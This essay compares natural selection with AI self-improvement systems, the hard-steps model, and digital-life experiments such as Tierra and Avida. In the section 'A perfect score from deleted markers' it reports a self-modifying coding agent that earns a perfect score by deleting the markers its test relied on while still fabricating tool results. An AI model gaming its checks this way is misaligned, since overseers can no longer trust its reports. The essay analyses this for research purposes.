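In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured how far selection can miss the best mutation rate in self-copying computer programs. They ran populations at 15 fixed rates for about 15,000 generations and found that roughly 4.6 mutations per genome per generation led to the highest fitness. Then they let the rate evolve. Populations that started at 0.001 stayed more than a hundred times below the best rate, and populations that started at 10 fell past it and kept falling. When organisms with the best long-term rate competed against otherwise identical ones that never mutated, the non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations.

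In a simpler world with few or no unfit intermediates between a population and its next improvement, evolved mutation rates came close to the best rate. When the researchers added more of these intermediates, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell. A low rate lengthens the wait for the next beneficial mutation, and during that wait even lower rates spread.

In a later study by Kumawat's team, digital organisms evolved higher mutation rates in alternating environments than in constant ones, but this does not show that those rates were best for the long term. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) found a similar contrast in genomes that controlled both the amount and direction of their own mutations. Genomes in a constant environment evolved to suppress mutation and got stuck when the researchers moved them to a new one. Populations in changing environments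 evolved mutations that reliably led to the fitter regions.

### How much faster is directed change?

None of these programs could change the standard that decided which candidates survived. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, consider agents that search for their own improvements and ask what happens if an evaluator guides the search toward the wrong goal.

In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions succeeds. Seeds that germinate either early or late in the spring are an example. If early germination succeeds with probability *p*, and a share *f* of a lineage's seeds germinate early, the lineage's average logarithmic growth per generation is

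log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

where *m* is the number of offspring that a successful seed leaves. Growth is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always germinated early would die out the first time late germination was the right choice. For any other *f*, the growth lost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and *f*, the same quantity that measured how badly the dry-year and wet-year plants fitted their climate.

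The environment then changes, and *p* moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new best behavior. The rest still have *f* = 0.4, so they grow about 8% less per generation. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of recovering by counting the generations until only 1% of the population's original loss remains.

| Type of evolution | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
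|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection changes the shares of the two lineages | 145 |
| Lamarckian | In addition, the old lineage learns, closes 10% of its remaining gap and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | In addition, the old lineage first tries a variant that closes up to 50% of the gap | 6.2 |

The second type is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Its figure follows from the loss being roughly proportional to the square of the gap. Closing 10% of the gap leaves 81% of the loss, and doing so 22 times leaves about 1%. Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the right lineage starts out rare. Growing from one in 10,000 to half the population takes nearly four fifths of the 145 generations.

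Learning does not always help. If the old lineage closes only 1% of its gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations, more than with selection alone. The learners improve just enough to lose the disadvantage that selection would have acted on, but they still reach the best behavior slowly.

The 6.2 generations also depend on a strong assumption. Every variant in the model moves toward the evaluator's target by a random distance, whereas mutations have no such tendency. With one variant per generation, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the whole advantage over Lamarckian evolution comes from this assumption. Choosing the best of ten variants lowers the time only to 3.9 generations. The model therefore shows how much it helps to know which direction to move in, but it does not explain how an agent would know this.

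### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Suppose that 0.6 is still the best behavior but the evaluator's target is 0.5, and that both search and learning follow the evaluator. The agents improve against this wrong target exactly as fast as before. Their measured loss falls a hundredfold in about 6 generations at the long-run rate. Their true loss levels off at a quarter of its original value, and generating more variants makes it level off sooner but no lower.

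The population as a whole can still recover, because in this model real outcomes decide who reproduces. The lineage at 0.6 grows about 2% faster per generation than the lineage that has settled at 0.5, and it eventually takes over. The population's true loss then falls at twice this growth advantage. Lo and Zhao's formulas give these times for a hundredfold reduction:

| Evaluator's target | Measured loss of the agents | True loss of the population |
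|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 6 generations | 6 generations |
| 0.50 | 6 generations | 114 generations |
| 0.59 | 6 generations | 11,000 generations |

These long-run rates leave out the time when the correct lineage is rare. The lineage would need about 460 additional generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population with a target of 0.50, and about 44,000 with a target of 0.59.

Selection takes longest to correct the smallest errors because they affect reproduction the least. A lineage at 0.59 already has less than 0.3% of the original loss, so in this model the remaining error hardly matters, even though it persists for thousands of generations. It would matter if it stood for something that barely affects reproduction, such as a rare but disastrous failure.

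The correction fails if no members of the correct lineage remain. The model has no mutation, so selection cannot bring back the missing behavior, and the population stays at 0.5. A developer who replaces each version of a system with its successor and keeps no others running is in this position from the start.

It also fails if the evaluator controls reproduction. Lo and Zhao do not model this case, but putting the wrong target into their growth formula gives a rough estimate. If individuals leave copies as though 0.5 were the best behavior, the correct lineage grows about 2% more slowly than the other, so its relative size halves about every 34 generations. Selection works as efficiently as before, but it now removes the only individuals that behave correctly.

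### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, test scores determine which versions produce new ones. The system is partly named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Most changes to a real AI system can't be proven beneficial in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests.

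The researchers started with one coding agent, a language model with code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few working offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Only the agents' code changes, while the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed.

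After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also carried over to a different language model: when the researchers swapped one in, the evolved code raised its SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

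Unlike natural selection, the archive keeps agents even when others outscore them. Twice in the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, an ancestor scored worse than its parent. In a natural population, fitter rivals might well have displaced those ancestors before their descendants could improve, as happened to the faster mutators in the 2008 experiments. The archive kept them, and their descendants went on to outscore every earlier agent. In a version without an archive, where each new agent replaced the last, one bad edit made later improvements harder.

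*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Lineage selection has a similar effect in nature, but only because some lines of descent outlast others. A program that computes such a score evaluates evolvability, which no natural population does or needs to do.

Zhang's team assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separately tested the ability to make improvements. Their agents contain one part that does a task and another that edits both parts. After the agents had evolved on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the researchers gave the editing part a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad math problems. Starting from the original task part, which scored zero, it produced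 graders that were 62% accurate within 50 rounds. Graders produced by the original editing part still scored zero in the typical run. The evolved task part was little help without the evolved editing part. This is good evidence that the agents had become better at making improvements, though part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format.

The advantage seems to have been mostly a head start. When both kinds of agent kept evolving for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 64% and the ones starting from scratch reached 61%, which is not a significant difference.

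In a further experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing which versions had offspring, but they still could not edit the tests. Starting from random choice, they reinvented a well-known formula for balancing promising options against untried ones. Their average score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule the researchers designed. None of these differences was significant either.

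### A perfect score from deleted markers

A fixed test did not prevent cheating. In the 2025 experiments, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything, such as a message that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this habit. Their code put special markers in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points.

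One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2, after only two edits in its lineage, by deleting the code that wrote the markers. The test then found no sign of imitation, although the model still made up results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers. Agents cheated like this more often when they could see the checking code.

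The agent altered only the evidence that the test relied on. The test therefore did not provide independent correction, even though the agent could not reach its code. Tumor cells that hide from the immune system still usually die with their host, but the Darwin Gödel Machine had no further check that would have eliminated the cheating agent, which people found by reading the code.

### Why no test can be perfect

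Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can be perfect for all programs, meaning that it always finishes, accepts every real improvement and rejects everything else.

The proof assumes that such a test exists and builds a program to defeat it. The current program answers some question incorrectly. Its proposed replacement runs the test on itself, then answers that question incorrectly if the test accepts it and correctly if the test rejects it. A standard theorem, proved by Stephen Kleene, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The test is therefore wrong in either case, because it accepts a replacement that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

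Letting the test use randomness does not help if it must still be right at least two thirds of the time in every case. Hiding the test makes it harder to write the program that the test gets wrong, but that program still exists. Giving up one of the two guarantees does help. A test that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. A Gödel machine, which accepts a change only with a proof, also avoids false acceptances and is more useful, but any such machine misses infinitely many real improvements.

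A time limit also blocks the trick. If the test runs each candidate for a fixed number of steps, the candidate cannot finish running the test on itself within that limit. The test can then measure perfectly what candidates do in the time allowed. Moser and colleagues show that selection by such a test can still go badly wrong over many rounds. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0. An update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. The measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, the measured score is 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5, even though every measurement was accurate. Testing again with a longer limit would have revealed the losses. Lenski's bacteria lost antibiotic resistance in a comparable way, because competition in the flasks never tested it.

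Natural selection provides neither of Moser's guarantees. In a standard model of chance in reproduction, a single new mutation that gives a 10% advantage still dies out about 82% of the time, and harmful mutations sometimes spread by drift. Populations can still improve because neither error has to be permanent. A mutation that spread by luck still faces competition in every later generation, and a useful one that died out can arise again. This process requires many copies and many deaths, and it can still fail, as it did for the *Pseudomonas* metapopulation that died out at its 48th switch. A single program that overwrites itself with each accepted update has no other copies to fall back on.

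The theorem applies only to fully automatic procedures, so it does not rule out a test that consults people. It also does not show that people would judge any better.

### Did evolution's better methods feed back?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, argued in 2008 that natural selection occasionally improved its own methods, for example through sex, but that these improvements never did much to produce further ones. He expected a program that could rewrite its own search method to be very different.

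With strong feedback, each improvement in method would bring the next one sooner. If the first doubling of evolution's speed had taken a billion years, and each later doubling half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would have fitted into two billion years. Nothing like this appears in the history of life. Sex can greatly increase the information that selection adds per generation, but no series of ever-quicker improvements is known to have followed it. Large animals probably adapt more slowly in calendar time than the microbes they descend from.

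The 2008 experiments on mutation rates suggest why. Sex speeds up the search for useful traits, which could in principle include better methods of evolving. But selection favors a method only through its effects on organisms that are already competing, and these effects often work against better methods. The clearest case of feedback is the *Pseudomonas* repeat, in which each added copy made further copies more likely, but this feedback sped up only one switch between two known forms.

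Yudkowsky's description of evolution fits the evidence well, but that doesn't mean a program will do better just because it can edit its own methods. In *Hyperagents*, the experienced agents improved faster at first but ended up roughly level with the inexperienced ones. The agents also could not retrain the language model they ran on, so the experiment is a weak test of what a system with full access to itself could do.

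Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 to using evolution as a guide to AI at all. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he describes a common picture in which an automatic search designs a generally intelligent machine from scratch, as evolution designed the brain, and its makers have little idea how it works. He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, which puts engineers in the place of evolution. Learning during a person's life corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained model.

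Byrnes points out that people who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and built something, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. He also argues that automatic search works best for algorithms that run quickly and are extremely complicated, such as those that recognize objects in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well because they can take weeks to run and rest on a few simple principles that people can work out.

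This is a strong objection to expecting AI to come from blind variation. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not contradict it, because people designed its search and the underlying model's learning algorithm, and its agents changed only tools and procedures. Their edits also resemble engineering more than mutation, since a language model read the failures and proposed fixes. But Byrnes's argument is about where designs come from, and a well-understood design can still be wrong. The Wright brothers, one of his examples, studied how birds soar but still had to test whether their machine would fly.

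## How much can one successful history show?

As far as anyone knows, natural selection has only once produced a species able to study its own origins. This one case proves that selection can build a human brain without an evaluator. We can learn much less from it about how likely that outcome was, because nobody can rerun the history or count the planets where selection produced no such species.

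### The planets without observers

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes this problem as an observation selection effect. Observers that evolved will always find that evolution produced observers on their planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere. Suppose the universe contains a trillion planets with life. About 100 billion of them would produce intelligent observers if each had a one-in-ten chance, and about a thousand would if the chance were one in a billion. Observers on any of these planets would see a successful history, so the success doesn't help them work out which chance is right.

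This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. It also works only if the universe is large. If there were only 100 planets, a one-in-ten chance of success on each would make at least one success almost certain, while a one-in-a-billion chance would make the probability of any success about one in ten million. Our existence would then be strong evidence for the higher chance.

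The answer also changes under the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. Among the trillion planets, the one-in-ten chance leads to 100 million times as many planets with observers, so someone who started out undecided should favor it by 100 million to one. Even if biologists found evidence that favored the lower chance by a million to one, the higher chance would still be ahead by 100 to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to reach such a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. The assumption doesn't favor the easiest possible evolution, though, because if intelligence usually arose quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

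Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right, so our existence alone is a weak basis for estimating the odds.

### The hard-steps model

The date of our arrival is more informative. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter asked why humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason why the time evolution needs should match a star's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have found ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it, and the few that do often produce it late. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our late arrival as only weak evidence that intelligence is slow to develop, but suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend much on how one defines intelligence.

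Carter's model assumes that evolution had to pass *n* "hard steps" in order, each so unlikely that its average waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime, *T*. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the average date of step *m* is

*mT*/(*n* + 1),

as Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, explains. Each step has the same small chance of happening in any year once the previous one has happened. The dates therefore fall like *n* points scattered at random along a line, which on average divide it evenly.

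The even spacing of the hard steps in Earth's history can't show whether a step had one chance in ten or one in a billion. The economist Robin Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone has to pick by blind trial within an hour. If a lock takes ten hours to open on average, the people who open it within the hour take just under half an hour on average. If it takes a million years, those who succeed in time still average half an hour.

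One successful history does limit the number of hard steps, the unlikely events that evolution needed to produce humans. If Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps, the share that finish this early is 0.8^*n*, which is 21% for seven steps but about one in five billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution cannot have passed hundreds of obstacles by luck. If the model is right, evolution needed luck for only a few events, and ordinary selection was enough for everything between them.

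An arrival at 80% fits four hard steps best, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Watson estimates fewer steps by allowing for slow changes to the planet. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis arose perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and cells with a nucleus arose a billion years or more before large animals. If such delays add up to *D*, the average date of the last step becomes (*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). With *T* = 5.7 billion years and *D* = 1.5 billion, the best fit is 2.7 steps. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus and humans.

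*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* questions whether there were any hard steps. An event may look unique because the other lineages that made the same change died out. The amoeba *Paulinella*, for example, acquired photosynthetic compartments from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of plants and algae. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably not know about them. The first lineage to make a change may also prevent others from repeating it by taking up the available food and space.

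The paper attributes our late arrival to the state of the planet. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. The paper does not claim to disprove Carter's model. Watson suggests that astronomers could help test the model by looking for oxygen together with methane in the air of planets around other stars. If they found both on many planets, photosynthesis would probably be common there and would no longer look like a hard step.

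The origin of life, the earliest candidate, may not have been hard either. Life had to start early if intelligence takes billions of years to follow, so its early start could be a selection effect. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) accounts for this. If life appeared within time *L* on a planet whose biosphere lasts for *T*, the evidence favors a typically fast start over a slow one by at least *T*/(2*L*), provided *T* is long enough. For a biosphere lasting 5.3 billion years, this is about 13 to one if life appeared within 200 million years, as the estimated age of the last common ancestor implies, but only about 4 to one if it took 700 million years, as less disputed traces imply. These ratios don't measure how hard the later steps were.

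These researchers disagree about how much luck evolution needed, but none of their explanations involves a judge.

### What evolved more than once

The selection effect hides how hard an evolutionary step was only if observers could not exist without it. Our existence required nervous systems but not echolocation in bats. Suppose that echolocation arises either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that finding it on Earth favors the second possibility by 100 to one.

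Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, mostly outside our ancestry. Intelligence also increased in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. These cases are good evidence that selection can produce clever animals from ancestors with simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck.

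However, animals with eyes inherited many of the same light-sensitive proteins, called opsins, and regulatory genes such as *PAX6*, the counterpart of the fruit fly's *eyeless*. Forty origins of eyes are therefore not forty independent tests of how easily these proteins and genes evolve. Human-level intelligence also has only one example, although humans may have prevented a second by driving their closest relatives to extinction.

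Replicated laboratory populations avoid the selection effect, because the experimenters also see the failures. All twelve of Lenski's populations became fitter. If each had only a 75% chance of becoming fitter, all twelve would do so about 3% of the time. But only one of the twelve evolved to feed on citrate, and the *Pseudomonas* repeat took over in only one metapopulation of four. Someone who knew only the successful population could not have guessed either number. These experiments began with cells that had billions of years of evolution behind them, so they cannot show how easily such cells arise.

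### Tierra and Avida

A computer can run evolution from the beginning many times, at least in a simplified world. The ecologist Thomas Ray tried this with Tierra, the world of self-copying programs mentioned earlier. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that selection by criteria built into a simulator could never be as creative as natural selection.

Ray still supplied a great deal. He wrote the first organism, an 80-instruction program that measured itself, reserved memory for a daughter and copied itself into that memory. He designed a language in which mutated programs would often still work, set the mutation rates and gave each program a share of processing time. A "reaper" removed programs when memory filled up, generally the oldest first, but programs that made errors moved up the queue. The rule about errors is a small judgment of quality, though nothing in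 Tierra rewarded complexity or any particular way of life.

Parasites evolved within the first few million executed instructions. One mutation in the ancestor changed the label at the start of its copying code into the label that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a daughter with no copying code. The daughter could still reproduce by running a neighbor's copying code. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Others became hyperparasites, which took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead. After the hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and then cheats that exploited those groups. The University of Delaware's magazine Messenger reports that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

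The novelty did not last. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated each program's complexity, meaning how many instructions' worth of information determined its behavior toward other programs. Over a run of six billion executed instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared halfway through the run had a complexity of only about 34.

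Standish notes that the history of life is subject to a selection effect, while Tierra is not. Observers can arise only in a world where complexity kept growing, so Earth may be an unusually successful case. But Tierra was also tiny, with memory for fewer than 400 programs of the ancestor's size, and these may soon have exhausted the possibilities of such a simple environment. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) points out that Ray also prevented programs from overwriting one another, which made long-term evolution possible but limited how they could interact.

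Avida, the system Kumawat's team later used, also started with a handwritten ancestor, but its designers rewarded chosen calculations with extra processing time. Adami and Brown's *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* describes programs that evolved code to read numbers, add them and output the result. According to Standish, complexity did rise with such rewards.

In 2003, Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 Avida populations evolved the ability to perform the hardest logical task when simpler tasks also earned rewards, but none of 50 did when only the hardest task earned them. The researchers did not specify how to perform it, but they did choose which simpler tasks to reward. Their list of rewarded tasks served as an evaluator of value, so Avida's progress does not show that selection without one can keep producing complexity.

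### Self-copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, also started without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, a computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split the result in two. The programs could rewrite themselves and each other, and no function scored them. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

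Self-copiers appeared even without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that the interactions were their main source. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that included some of the same researchers, tested this conclusion in *BFF* using a program that detects self-copiers before they spread. They compared the soup with randomly generated programs.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
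|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup wrote | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful value made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction was therefore not an especially good way of finding the first self-copier, although a self-copier could not spread without it. Selection cannot explain the first one either, since it needs something that already reproduces. The event was likely because the designers chose a language in which short self-copiers exist. In another language, SUBLEQ, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions.

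The soups kept changing after self-copiers had taken over. In a version that used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, early self-copiers copied two bytes at a time. Later ones, which used an instruction that copies a whole block, replaced them. The researchers leave open how much complexity could arise in this way. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes one limit, which is that the software that carries out the instructions is fixed, so the meaning of the instructions cannot evolve with the programs.

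### Adding tasks to the soup

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random programs and rewarded those that completed a task. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs into 32 niches and gave each niche a formula to calculate. A program that got three test inputs right could always start an interaction, except that slow work slightly reduced its chance. Other programs could start one 30% of the time. Passing the test did not copy a program, so it still had to evolve a way to copy itself within 32 bytes.

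Copying and calculating evolved together. The early self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Programs that used the block-copy instruction needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation. These programs took over faster when there were tasks, but they also took over without tasks, because mutations were less likely to break them. No function scored how well programs copied themselves, so copying improved without an evaluator.

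The researchers then removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives. Programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time, but it consistently took over only when there were arithmetic tasks. Without them, it still hadn't fully taken over after ten million rounds. In this case, an evaluator of arithmetic helped selection improve reproduction, which nobody was evaluating.

Progress on the tasks depended on contact between niches. When 5% of interactions drew a partner from anywhere in the population, programs that could solve an easy formula sometimes spread to a harder niche and adapted to it. Programs in completely separate niches solved only the simplest formulas. Giving a single task all 524,288 programs didn't help much, and neither did partial credit for nearly correct answers. Programs solved more of the hard tasks when the researchers built in perfect copying. The tasks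 were all of one kind, and the 32-byte limit restricted how complex a solution could become, so the experiment does not show that novelty would continue indefinitely.

### Rewarding difference

Cicala and colleagues connect the failure of the single-task populations to what Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call the objective paradox. Selecting directly for a difficult goal can prevent a search from reaching it, because the necessary early steps may not look like progress. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and favors candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

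In 2011, they tested it on simulated robots in a maze with many dead ends. Selecting the robots that finished nearest the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, because robots collected in dead ends near the exit. Selecting those that finished far from where others had finished solved it in 39 of 40, because robots that reached new places eventually reached the exit.

Novelty search drops the objective but keeps an evaluator, a function that scores every robot by a standard people chose. If the program had compared the robots' speeds instead of their final positions, it would have rewarded new speeds, whether or not they helped a robot explore. Under natural selection, being different helps a new form spread only if it helps the form reproduce, perhaps by letting it use food that others leave alone.

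### The cost of searching without a judge

Evolution took about four billion years to produce humans. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Most left no living descendants, and biologists estimate that more than 99% of all species have died out.

Even modest improvements take a large number of trials. Each of Lenski's twelve populations grows from about 5 million cells to 500 million every day. Over 85,000 generations, all twelve together produce nearly 80 trillion new cells. Cicala's soup held about 500,000 programs and ran for a million rounds. Counting one test per program per round, it needed about 500 billion tests to evolve programs 32 bytes long.

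Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost of repeating the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They assumed that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, a figure they reached by estimating 10^24 for insects and allowing ten times as many for all animals together. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. Squeezing a billion years into one year therefore requires

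10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second.

The estimates range from 10^31 operations per second for simpler models to 10^44 for more detailed ones. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached about 10^16, and supercomputers have since passed 10^18.

A deliberate search for intelligence could probably use much less computation than simulating evolution would. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it involved other things, such as contests between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or of 10^25, and they see no good way to tell which. Some of the savings would come from testing directly for intelligence, which requires adding an evaluator.

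The estimate also covers only one planet, where the search succeeded. A faithful rerun would need about ten attempts on average if one living planet in ten produces intelligence, but about a billion if only one in a billion does.
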